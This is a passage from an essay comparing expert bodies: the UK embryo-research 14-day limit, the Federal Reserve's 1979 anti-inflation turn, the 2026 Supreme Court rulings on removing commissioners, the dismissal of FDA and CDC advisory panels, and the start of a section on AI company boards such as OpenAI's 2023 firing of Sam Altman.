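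That is a fair description of the limit's direct effect before 2016. Researchers who wanted embryonic stem cells, for instance, took them from embryos about five days old. As late as 2015, Hammond-Browning wrote that there were no serious calls to extend the limit. But if the symbol helped persuade Parliament to allow research at all, it had a large indirect effect, because scientists got permission for feasible experiments by giving up some they couldn't do.

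In 2016 one team in Britain and another in the United States reported growing embryos for up to 14 days. Both stopped by the fourteenth day or when the primitive streak formed. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* says that the law required the British team to stop, while the American team was respecting an international norm. This is the best evidence that the limit has changed what scientists do, and the American team's decision suggests that it has had some effect outside Britain, though part of the credit for that effect belongs to the American board of 1979.

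The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, reported in June 2026 that scientists now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, not because the embryos would die anyway. The Progress Educational Trust thinks the limit also discourages projects that would end shortly before day 14, because they have more trouble getting permission and funding. The trust wants a longer limit, so it has a reason to stress the current one's drawbacks. Still, a researcher might well hesitate to plan an experiment that could become a crime if it ran a day late.

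### Twenty-eight days or thirty

Soon after the 2016 results, Warnock advised against changing the limit quickly. She told the Observer that researchers should first make full use of the extra days they had just gained. She feared that opponents would use any attempt at an extension to attack embryo research as a whole.

In May 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited activities and called for public discussion of the subject. It thought such work could go through a special review where the public broadly supported it and the law allowed it. British law did not allow it, so the new guidelines had no direct effect in Britain.

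In November 2024, the board of the HFEA, which Parliament created to enforce the 14-day limit, decided on balance to recommend extending it to 28 days. *HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo* reports that the board acknowledged the arguments of people who opposed all embryo research and of others who thought scientists should learn more about the first 14 days before asking for more time. The Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* gives the hope of learning more about miscarriage and genetic conditions as the main reason for the extension.

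In December 2026 the Nuffield Council recommended a limit of 30 days. Its review included a citizens' summit of 110 people and discussions with groups that medical researchers often overlook. Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, welcomed this approach because she considers the limit an ethical question for society rather than a scientific one. She also thinks many of the conditions people want scientists to study arise between days 14 and 30.

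Smajdor objected that the public had heard about these benefits from scientists, who have the most to gain directly from a longer limit. She recalled that scientists had once promised embryonic stem cell cures for all kinds of diseases, and that those promises now look exaggerated. This is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of new treatments, but it is a weaker objection to studying the third and fourth weeks of development, about which scientists know relatively little.

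A longer limit would also leave a gap in the law. Scientists can now use stem cells to make structures that resemble early embryos, but British rules on embryo research do not cover them. In 2024 two organisations published a voluntary code for this work. The Nuffield Council wants Parliament to treat these structures separately from embryos, but to prohibit implanting them in a person or an animal.

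Only Parliament can change the 14-day limit. If it adopts the Nuffield Council's figure, the Warnock Committee's limit will have stayed in place for about ten years after it began to stop experiments. Researchers would still need an HFEA licence to grow an embryo to the thirtieth day.

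## Central bank committees, which hold the power to decide

Central bank committees steer an economy rather than a new technology, but they belong in this comparison because they can act on their own decisions. The Warnock Committee had to wait six years for Parliament to turn its limit into law. When the US Federal Reserve's committee votes to raise interest rates, they go up almost at once, without the approval of the president or Congress.

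The best-known use of that power began on 6 October 1979, when the committee adopted a policy that brought inflation down from about 12 percent to 4 percent in a little over three years, but also raised American unemployment to its highest level since before the Second World War. It is one of the clearest cases of a small appointed body changing the course of events, although the committee had held the same legal power throughout the years of high inflation.

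### Twelve votes in Washington and nine in London

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) has twelve votes. Seven belong to the governors of the Federal Reserve Board, whom the US president nominates and the Senate confirms for fourteen-year terms. The president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York always has a vote, and the heads of the eleven other regional banks take turns holding the remaining four. One governor's term ends every two years, so a US president can count on filling only two of the seven seats in four years, although many governors leave early. The US president can remove a governor only "for cause" and does not appoint the heads of the regional banks.

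The FOMC's main instrument is the federal funds rate, the interest rate banks charge each other for overnight loans. When it rises, mortgages and business loans become more expensive, so people and companies spend less. Companies then find it harder to raise prices, and some lay off workers.

In Britain, the chancellor of the exchequer (the finance minister) controlled interest rates until May 1997, when a new government gave the job to the Bank of England. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) has nine members with one vote each: the governor, three deputy governors, the chief economist and four outsiders whom the chancellor appoints for three-year terms. They set Bank Rate, the interest rate the Bank pays on commercial banks' deposits. The Bank can dismiss a member only with the chancellor's consent and on narrow grounds, such as long absence, bankruptcy or unfitness. It publishes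 how each member voted, and Mervyn King lost several votes while he was governor.

Elected politicians still set the aims. The chancellor gives the MPC its inflation target, now 2 percent, and the Treasury can take back control of interest rates in an extreme emergency if Parliament approves. Congress has told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, though the Fed chose its own 2 percent inflation target in 2012. Delegated monetary policy is easier to supervise than most delegated work because statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, while there is no comparable measure of how well a committee is managing dangerous pathogens or AI.

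### Letting the interest rate go

Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979. The Fed had been raising interest rates, but in small steps and usually too late to catch up with inflation. On 18 September the governors voted only 4 to 3 to raise the rate at which they lent to banks, and investors concluded that the Fed would not go much further.

Volcker called the FOMC to an unannounced meeting on 6 October. Until then, the committee chose a narrow range for the federal funds rate, and traders at the New York Fed bought or sold government securities to keep the rate within it. The members voted unanimously to control the quantity of bank reserves instead, the money that banks hold at the Fed. Banks needed reserves to back their deposits, so slower growth in reserves would slow the growth of money. If banks wanted more reserves than the Fed supplied, they would bid up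 the federal funds rate. The committee at first let the rate move between 11.5 and 15.5 percent, and later let it rise well above that.

The new method had a political advantage. Hardly any member would have voted for an interest rate of 19 percent, but they could vote for slower growth in the money supply and let the market push the rate that high.

| Month | Federal funds rate (%) | Inflation over 12 months (%) | Unemployment (%) |
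|---|---|---|---|
| September 1979 | 11.4 | 12.2 | 5.9 |
| April 1980 | 17.6 | 14.7 | 6.9 |
| July 1980 | 9.0 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| June 1981 | 19.1 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| December 1982 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 10.8 |

In March 1980 President Carter asked the Fed to impose controls on credit. Consumers abruptly stopped borrowing, and the economy shrank so fast that the Fed let interest rates fall by half by the middle of the year. Inflation had barely moved, so the committee had to start raising rates again that autumn.

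A rough estimate of the extra unemployment from 1980 to 1984 is nearly 13 million person-years. If 6 percent is taken as normal unemployment, the excess over those five years adds up to about 11.6 percentage points, in a labour force of about 110 million. Few appointed committees have deliberately caused so much hardship, although some of it would have happened anyway, because oil prices had more than doubled in 1979 and no government could have let inflation continue forever.

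### Volcker, his colleagues and two presidents

Legal protection from dismissal can't explain why the Fed acted in 1979, because Arthur Burns, chairman from 1970 to 1978, had the same protection and inflation rose a great deal during his term. President Nixon had pressed him for easy money before the 1972 election. In a lecture six days before the October meeting, Burns said that the Fed could have stopped the inflation, but that the political currents of the time had kept it from doing so.

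Volcker's arrival is the obvious difference, although the committee had started to move before he took charge. In *The FOMC versus the Staff* (2008), the economists Christina and David Romer compared the committee's forecasts with those of the Fed's staff and singled out the meeting of July 1979, when Volcker was still head of the New York bank. They found that members expected more inflation than the staff did and tightened policy more than the staff's forecast would usually have led them to. The committee did the same in February 1982, when unemployment was already close to 9 percent. But without Volcker, governors who had split 4 to 3 over half a percentage point would probably have kept raising rates in small steps. He found a method that all of them could support and held them to it for three years.

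Carter had appointed Volcker knowing that he favoured tighter money. Carter's economic advisers had doubts about the new method, but Carter did not try to stop it. The Fed was raising rates again in the last weeks before the 1980 election, and Carter, who lost, complained about this publicly. It is very hard to imagine a president choosing that timing, so the committee's delegated power probably mattered most here.

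Ronald Reagan was more patient than many in Congress, where members introduced bills to force interest rates down or curb the Fed's independence. In February 1982 he publicly expressed confidence in the Fed's policies, and in 1983 he reappointed Volcker. Reagan and an angry Congress could together have changed the Federal Reserve Act, so the Fed also needed his tolerance.

In Britain, by comparison, the chancellor still controlled interest rates. Margaret Thatcher's government raised them to 17 percent in November 1979. Inflation fell from almost 22 percent in May 1980 to less than 4 percent three years later, and unemployment passed three million. An elected government could therefore do much the same thing if it was willing to accept a deep recession. Without an independent committee, the United States would probably still have brought inflation down, but later and more gently, and perhaps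 only after another failed attempt.

On the four questions, the FOMC of 1979 does at least as well as any body discussed so far. Its members had not settled their policy beforehand, they broke with their own past practice, and they did not need anyone else to follow their advice. They dropped the new method in autumn 1982, but its result lasted much longer. Annual inflation did not reach 7 percent again until December 2021.

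### Independence and inflation

Economists have tried to measure whether independence generally lowers inflation. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers scored the central banks of sixteen rich countries for independence and compared the scores with average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent banks and inflation of about 3 percent. New Zealand, Spain and Italy had the least independent banks and inflation between 7 and 9 percent. Independence had no visible relation to economic growth or unemployment, so it seemed to lower inflation without harming either.

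Sixteen countries is a small sample, and a dislike of inflation might explain both independent central banks and low inflation. Germans' dislike of inflation after the hyperinflation of 1923 led them to set up an independent central bank, but they might have insisted on stable prices under any central bank. The economist Adam Posen argued that banks and other financial firms oppose inflation and lobby for independent central banks. When he accounted for the strength of that opposition, independence no longer predicted lower inflation.

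A larger 1992 study by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti covered up to 72 countries. It found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in poorer ones, where practice often differed from the law. In the poorer countries, inflation was higher where the head of the central bank changed more often. Here too, causation could run in either direction, since governments may sack governors because inflation is high.

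Sudden changes within one country are better evidence. After Britain announced the Bank of England's independence on 6 May 1997, investors' expectations of long-run inflation, judging by bond prices, soon fell by several tenths of a percentage point. The fall shows only what investors believed, but the German memory of 1923 can't explain it. Turkey went in the other direction in March 2021, when President Erdoğan dismissed the head of the central bank two days after a large rise in interest rates. The new head cut rates, and inflation rose from about 16 percent to 85 percent by October 2022. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine raised prices everywhere, but by far less in most countries.

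Central bank independence probably lowers inflation, but by less than the comparison of sixteen countries suggests, and only where politicians respect it. The effect also depends on whom they appoint, as Burns and Volcker showed.

### What the members add to the staff

A government that wants an independent central bank could let one person set interest rates instead of a committee. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, and John Morgan compared the two in an experiment with Princeton students, and published the results in 2005. The students set the interest rate for a simulated economy, playing some rounds alone and others in groups of five. Each round lasted twenty periods. At some point in the first ten, a shock hit the economy, and the students had to notice it through random noise. They lost points when unemployment or inflation strayed from its target, and each time they changed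 the rate.

The groups scored about 3.5 percent higher and, contrary to what Blinder had expected, were no slower to react. Requiring a unanimous decision rather than a majority made no real difference. In a later experiment, groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one. This seems to count against giving Volcker much of the credit, but nobody in a laboratory loses a job or a farm because of the interest rate, so a leader there has little chance to show courage.

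Real committee members also have hundreds of professionals working for them, and Romer and Romer asked whether the members improved on their work. The staff makes a forecast before every meeting. Twice a year the FOMC's members, who have seen it, make their own. Romer and Romer took the forecasts from 1979 to 2001 and estimated the equation

X = a + bS + cP,

where X is what actually happened, S is the staff's forecast and P is the policymakers'. If the members add useful information, c should be positive.

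For inflation, the weight on the staff's forecast (b) was 1.10 and the weight on the committee's (c) was −0.10. When the committee forecast inflation one point higher than the staff did, someone using both forecasts should therefore have lowered the staff's figure by a tenth of a point, an adjustment statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results for unemployment were similar, with a weight of about one on the staff and about zero on the committee. For economic growth, the committee had the larger weight, 0.63 against 0.25, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

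The gap in accuracy was small. The mean squared error for inflation was 0.89 for the committee and 0.71 for the staff, so typical errors were about 0.94 and 0.84 percentage points. Romer and Romer also suspected that the members acted on their mistaken forecasts. When the committee's inflation forecast was a point above the staff's, the federal funds rate tended to rise by an extra 0.3 points. But the difference between the two forecasts had a standard deviation of only 0.28 points, and a disagreement of that size would have moved the rate by less than a tenth of a point. The meetings of July 1979 and February 1982 were unusual.

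In *Does the FOMC Have Expertise, and Can It Forecast?*, Franses, McAleer and Legerstee (2008) objected to the harsh tone of these conclusions and to the statistical method. They compared forecast errors over the same 68 forecasts and called the result a tie, because the staff did better on inflation, the committee did better on growth, and unemployment was too close to call. They also found "statistically significant expertise" in the committee's forecasts, meaning that the members' forecasts depended on more than the staff's forecast, for instance on recent inflation and unemployment. This shows that the members added something, but not that what they added was right.

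Later results are more favourable to the committee. Even in the original data, the members' growth forecasts became useful after 1990. *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited* (Binder and Wetzel, 2018) found that policymakers had improved on the staff's forecasts in more recent years, and that they added more when economic conditions were bad or uncertain. A committee is most needed in those conditions, so this is a better defence of the FOMC than merely matching the staff on average would be.

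The economist Lars Svensson, whom Romer and Romer cite, thinks a committee should take the staff's forecasts as given, rather than make its own, and judge which outcome is best for society. Volcker's committee is remembered for a judgement of that kind, that lower inflation was worth a severe recession. The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 also made a value judgement, but President Truman was free to ignore it.

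### Two rulings on one day

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided two cases about whether a president may dismiss members of commissions that Congress meant to be independent.

The first concerned Rebecca Slaughter, one of five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and enforces competition law. A statute allowed the president to remove her only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump fired her in March 2025 without alleging any of these, saying that her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The Court had upheld that statute in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*, reasoning that the FTC did not exercise executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president.

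The Supreme Court overruled that decision 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The FTC writes rules that have the force of law, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, held that all of this is executive power and that anyone who exercises it must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. Congress therefore can't prevent the president from firing such officials at will.

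The second case concerned Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038. In August 2025 Trump tried to fire her over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed, which she denies. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled, this time by 5–4, that she could stay in office while her lawsuit continues. Roberts, writing for the majority, held that the president had to tell her the evidence against her and give her a chance to reply, and that the protection of Fed governors is constitutional.

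The difference between the two cases rests mainly on history. The First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, were largely free of presidential control, and Roberts placed the Fed in the same tradition. He could have argued more broadly that some decisions go badly when politicians make them with an election in mind, as the evidence on inflation suggests, but that argument would cover many other agencies. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented in *Slaughter*, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. According to the ABA Journal, she called the majority's theory "half-baked" and predicted chaos at agencies that Congress had built around technical knowledge.

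Roberts has a point about accountability, since nobody could vote against the committee that raised interest rates to 19 percent. But the same point makes the Fed a strange exception to his rule, because the Fed has more power over people's lives than the FTC does.

### A commission without tenure

Under these rulings, Congress must choose between giving a commission executive power and protecting its members from dismissal. Suppose it created a five-member commission to license advanced AI models, with seven-year terms and dismissal only for misconduct. Licensing, writing binding rules and punishing violators would all very likely count as executive power, so the next president could dismiss all five members on the first day. Their seven-year terms would then be only a ceiling on their time in office, as Roberts put it in *Cook*.

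The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) predicts the same for dozens of existing commissions. It lists some tools Congress still has. Congress could require a quorum, which would let the Senate stop a commission from acting by refusing to confirm new members. It could also require more than a bare majority for any decision, so that at least one member from the other party would have to agree.

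These rules are weaker substitutes than they look, because they can stop a commission from acting but don't protect its members from being fired. A president can halt a commission's work by firing enough members to leave it without a quorum. A president can also clear the way for it to act by firing the dissenters, as Trump did at the FTC, unless the law sets the required votes as a share of all seats, including empty ones.

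A body that only investigates and reports has a better chance of keeping its protection. Roberts noted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and he cited an earlier decision that treated investigating and informing as a help to Congress. But the Court did not say where the line is. A commission that could demand a company's safety records and publish what it found might keep its protection, while one that could fine the company for refusing probably would not.

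Congress can't easily avoid the problem by giving the job to the Fed. Roberts added in a footnote that the Court was not suggesting Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. Even the Fed's present powers are in some doubt. *SCOTUS*, an analysis by the law firm Jones Day, quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett asking whether all of them are closely enough connected to monetary policy, and what happens to them if they aren't.

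The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests the Court might accept protection from removal for officials at other agencies if something similar existed when the country was founded. It is hard to see what that would be for an AI regulator. The Court also left open whether Congress can still protect the judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and it did not address lower-ranking officials appointed by agency heads.

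### Lisa Cook's hearing

The Supreme Court did not decide whether Trump may remove Cook. It rejected both the government's view that almost any concern about a governor is enough and Cook's much stricter definition. It wanted a "substantial threshold" that would depend on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it related to the governor's work. Judges should ask whether the charge shows that she is unfit for the job or is a pretext for finding a "more congenial" replacement. Pretext is a serious possibility because Trump has repeatedly demanded lower interest rates (Rugaber, 2026, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*).

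The Court also left Trump free to try again with a proper procedure. In October the White House set up a "committee of inquiry" to advise whether there is cause to fire Cook. Its members are Trump's chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, and two other officials Trump chose for senior posts, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Cook's lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made and said she would not attend. The administration has threatened to go ahead without her.

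The hearing is scheduled for 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026) reports that both sides have asked the judge to pause Cook's lawsuit. If Trump fires her again, the courts will have to decide whether an unproven accusation about a mortgage from before she took office is sufficient cause.

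## How often governments follow expert advice and how they replace advisers

The US government's roughly 1,000 advisory committees are a better guide to what expert advice usually achieves than a famous case like the Interim Committee. The best records come from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. The FDA sometimes asks a panel of outside specialists to vote before it decides, and it follows the panel's vote nearly nine times in ten.

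That figure includes every case in which the agency already agreed with the panel. It also does not account for officials' power to choose the panel's members. Since 2025 the Trump administration has dismissed advisers or disbanded their panels on an unusual scale.

### 298 votes on medicines

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees between 2010 and 2021. The agency's decision matched the committee's vote in 262 of the 298 cases they could compare, or 88 percent. Earlier researchers had found somewhat more disagreement, with 28 percent for new drugs from 1997 to 2006 and 22 percent in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), which covers 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015.

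The two more recent studies differ on whether the FDA was stricter than its advisers, largely because they followed decisions for different lengths of time. The FDA was stricter in 75 percent of the disagreements in the 2008–2015 data, but laxer in 26 of 36 in the later data. The earlier study looked only at the first year after each vote. When Daval and colleagues did the same for new drugs and new uses of old ones, the FDA was stricter in 27 of 38 disagreements, or 71 percent. After the first year, it approved more drugs, including many that the committees had voted against.

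| New drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Committee against, FDA did not approve | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The second column leaves out eight votes that the committees took again at a later meeting.

When the FDA approves a drug long after its advisers voted against it, it may be responding to new evidence rather than ignoring them. Approval took a median of 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one, and in that time a company could run another trial and answer the committee's objections. But the FDA seldom asked the committee whether the new evidence was good enough. In the six cases where it did, the committee changed its vote and the FDA approved the drug. In some other cases, the FDA simply overruled its advisers. They wanted to wait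 for trial results on the cancer drug selinexor, but the FDA approved it before the results arrived.

Vaccine policy has no comparable tally, but for decades the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its vaccination schedules only after its Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices had made a recommendation. Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, describes this practice in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

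### What the 88 percent includes

The committees favoured 147 of the 207 new drugs in the final count, and the FDA approved 162. If they had decided independently at those rates, they would still have agreed on about 62 percent of the drugs by chance. The actual rate of agreement is well above that, but 62 percent is a fairer baseline than zero.

The advisers and the agency's own staff read the same trial results, so if a drug plainly works, both will probably support it. The committee can therefore be right every time without changing any of the agency's decisions. Daval and colleagues acknowledge this explanation for the agreement between them, and also the possibility that the FDA organises a committee to favour the decision it wants.

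The FDA can influence the advice it gets through the wording of its questions. Asking whether approval should "be delayed" may get a different answer from asking whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The agency also adds temporary members for particular meetings. According to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, they made up half of the voters at 88 meetings. The majority of temporary members agreed with the FDA's decision at 77 of those meetings, and the majority of permanent members agreed with it at 71. A gap of six meetings could easily be chance, so this is not good evidence that the agency was choosing temporary members who would agree with it.

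When the FDA chooses to consult its advisers may matter more than how often it agrees with them. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but only 18 times in 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that committees had reviewed more than half of new drugs before approval in 2010, and 6 percent in 2021. The rate of agreement hardly changed, because it covers only the meetings that took place. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, suggests that the agency avoids going back to its advisers before a controversial reversal, to protect its reputation. A more charitable explanation is that meetings are expensive and the FDA now saves them for drugs it is really unsure about. If so, each remaining vote might carry more weight than before.

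### How to separate influence from agreement

A better study would start with what the agency thought before the meeting. Suppose FDA staff and the committee agree on 85 drugs out of 100. If the agency sides with its staff on the other 15, the committee has changed nothing, yet the agency has followed 85 percent of the committee's advice. Researchers can therefore learn whether the advisers matter only from the 15 disputed drugs. The FDA usually publishes a staff assessment before a meeting, so researchers could code each one as favourable or unfavourable and compare it with the final decision. Romer and Romer used similar logic when they compared the Federal Reserve's policymakers with their staff. This method is weaker if staff who expect a hostile committee adjust their assessment in advance, as they may.

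Another approach is to compare drugs that narrowly won committee votes with drugs that narrowly lost them. A drug that wins 8–7 is probably much like one that loses 7–8, so a large difference in approval rates between the two groups would suggest that the vote itself influenced the FDA's decisions. But there are few such votes, and the FDA and its committees disagreed more often when the committee was divided. An agency might treat 8–7 and 7–8 votes alike and still take a unanimous vote very seriously.

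The best way to measure a committee's influence would be to send a random half of borderline applications to the committee and decide the rest without one. None of the three FDA studies uses any of these designs. They count how often the agency's decision matched the committee's advice, which helps identify a committee that the agency ignores but doesn't measure how much a committee changes decisions.

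For now, when officials follow advice reluctantly, that is better evidence that it influenced them than a decision that simply matches the advisers' vote. Juan Meza, a mathematician, once served on a committee that advised the Department of Energy against buying into a supercomputer project. In Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026), Meza recalls that the department's leaders reluctantly gave up the project.

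### Seventeen vaccine advisers

The vaccine committee is advisory, but Congress has given its recommendations legal and financial consequences. Once the CDC adopts a recommendation, private insurers must cover the vaccine at no cost to the patient. A federal programme also buys vaccines for children from the committee's list. An official who wants to change vaccine policy therefore has good reason to care who sits on the committee.

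On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members. Kennedy, a longtime opponent of vaccines, said that key panels had conflicts of interest and that the change would restore public confidence. He announced the first replacements two days later. Choosing members had previously taken about two years.

The new committee voted in June against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative. In September it stopped recommending COVID-19 vaccination as routine and left the decision to patients and their doctors. In December it voted 8 to 3 for a similar change to the hepatitis B vaccine for newborns whose mothers have tested negative for the virus. The CDC adopted all three changes. By the measure that researchers use for the FDA, the agency followed its advisers every time, but we can infer very little from that about who influenced whom. Kennedy had already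 ordered the CDC in May, without consulting the old committee, to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women.

Even the new members had no say in the biggest change, made on 5 January 2026, when the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11. President Trump had asked for a schedule closer to those of other rich countries, and the heads of three other health agencies recommended the cut.

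The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, partly under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The Act requires each committee to have a charter, meet in public with limited exceptions and open its records. Its membership must also be "fairly balanced" in points of view and in the work the committee does. The government argued that the new members all had advanced degrees and a wide range of clinical and research experience.

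On 16 March Murphy ruled that the groups would probably win. He found that at most six of the fifteen current members had meaningful experience with vaccines, and that the government had ignored its own selection procedures. He blocked thirteen appointments, the three votes and the January schedule. He also held that when Congress tied benefits to the committee's recommendations, it required the CDC to at least consult the committee.

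The argument about procedure is the stronger part of the ruling on membership. Murphy also assessed the scientists' careers one by one, which is an awkward task for a judge, and some of his conclusions were debatable. He decided, for instance, that early research on mRNA technology more than thirty years ago did not make someone a vaccine expert today. But the government gave him little evidence of their expertise beyond the short biographies on the committee's website.

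The government appealed only against the block on the thirteen appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, its lawyer said that the order was keeping the committee from meeting, because a court might block any new members too. The appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, complained that Murphy had not explained what authorised him to block the appointments (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). By then the committee had cancelled two meetings and had not met since the ruling. The order blocked most of Kennedy's appointees but did not reinstate the 17 people he had dismissed, so the CDC was not getting advice on new vaccines in the way Congress had planned.

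The Act may also no longer apply to the committee. A government filing, *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), describes an exchange over whether a 2025 Supreme Court decision had removed the committee from the Act's coverage. The medical groups said it had not, because the committee's recommendations have no effect until the CDC's director adopts them. If the groups are wrong, giving a committee's advice more legal force could mean losing the protection of the Act's balanced-membership rule.

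### Easier to abolish than to pack

The Act regulates how a committee works while it exists. It doesn't require an agency to seek or follow the committee's advice, and it doesn't protect members from dismissal. It also lets agency leaders close most committees that Congress did not create. An official who wants to avoid unwelcome advice therefore takes less legal risk by abolishing a committee than by filling it with allies.

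The Healthcare Infection Control Practices Advisory Committee, which advised the CDC on preventing infections in hospitals, ended this way in 2025. The White House did not explain individual closures, but said the dissolved committees "were found to be redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective". Hilary Babcock, a former member, told Michigan Public that CDC staff know the research but don't work in hospitals. Babcock was particularly worried about *Candida auris*, a drug-resistant fungus that can kill patients. According to Babcock, the CDC has interim guidance on the fungus but is not updating it. Closing the committee may have caused this, but the CDC has also had other troubles, and the committee might not have finished new guidance by now.

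The administration ended about 160 committees in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*. The average since 1997 had been 39 a year, and earlier governments had usually created more committees than they closed. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* reports that even some scientists and agency employees saw good reasons to merge committees or end those that were no longer needed. But in almost a third of the 2025 closures, the agency responsible had wanted to keep the committee, which makes it hard to believe that all of them were useless. Saving money can't have been much of a reason either. The Department of Agriculture's committee on fruit and vegetables, for example, cost $81,000 in its last full year.

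Brian Feinstein, a legal scholar, finds the closures puzzling for a different reason. Conservative presidents have often used advisory committees to counterbalance career civil servants, by appointing experts closer to their own views, and abolishing the committees gives up that advantage.

Congress created more than 580 of the committees, and agencies can't abolish many of these on their own, but they can leave the seats empty. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of about a dozen committees and did not replace them. The biosecurity board was down to five listed members by September 2026. Agencies can also move the work elsewhere. The National Institutes of Health closed more than two dozen boards, most of which reviewed grant applications, and gave much of their work to temporary panels that the Act does not cover.

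A later president who wanted to restore the old committees would have to go through the slow procedure for creating new ones under the Act, which was meant to keep advisers accountable.

### An email to the National Science Board

Congress created the National Science Board in 1950 to help run the National Science Foundation, which now spends about $9 billion a year on research. The board sets policy for the foundation, approves its largest awards and advises the president and Congress. Its members serve staggered six-year terms so that the whole board never changes at once. On 24 April 2026 all 22 members learned by email that their positions were "terminated, effective immediately", as CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation* (2026) reports.

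The White House gave its reason only after the news came out. It cited *Arthrex*, a 2021 decision in which the Supreme Court held that officials without Senate confirmation can't make certain final decisions unless a confirmed official can review them. The Senate stopped confirming the board's members after a 2011 change in the law. A spokesperson said the White House wanted to work with Congress to update the statute.

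In *Administration Explains National Science Board Firing as Criticism Grows* (Taylor, 2026), Julia Phillips, one of the dismissed members, replied that the board knew about *Arthrex* and had been careful to call its positions recommendations rather than orders. The article also quotes Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who said that if there was a real legal problem, the administration should have gone to Congress instead of firing everyone. She added that Trump had appointed a third of the board himself.

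The legal question has some merit. Congress gave the board real powers, and the foundation had been without a Senate-confirmed director for a year, so it was unclear who could review the board's decisions. But firing the members doesn't solve this, because any replacements Trump appointed under the same statute would raise the same problem. In *Arthrex*, the Court dealt with this by letting a Senate-confirmed official review the patent judges' decisions.

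No court appears to have ruled on the dismissals. A lawsuit would probably fail after *Slaughter*, even if the members could show that Congress meant their six-year terms to protect them from dismissal, because approving government grants looks a lot like executive power.

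## Oversight boards and trusts inside AI companies

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. Unlike the vaccine advisers whom Kennedy dismissed in 2025, these directors had real legal power, but it was not enough to keep Altman out.

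AI companies have tried other arrangements since. OpenAI has a committee that can hold back a new model. Anthropic has a trust that elects most of its directors. In autumn 2026 both companies agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. There is no clear public case yet of any of these stopping a company from doing what its managers wanted, but so much of their work is secret that one could exist.

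### Five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated mission was to benefit all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money, capped investors' profits, and left the nonprofit's board in charge. Investors had no vote on who ran the company, and OpenAI warned them that it might be wise to consider their money a donation. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 without getting a seat on the board. The directors chose their own successors, and their legal duty was to the mission.

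The board had six members that November. Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outsiders. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to remove Altman. According to *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024), they told the public only that he had been "not consistently candid" with them, which in their view threatened the company's mission. A law firm that later reviewed the episode found that they had acted within their broad discretion, though it did not think Altman's conduct had required dismissal.

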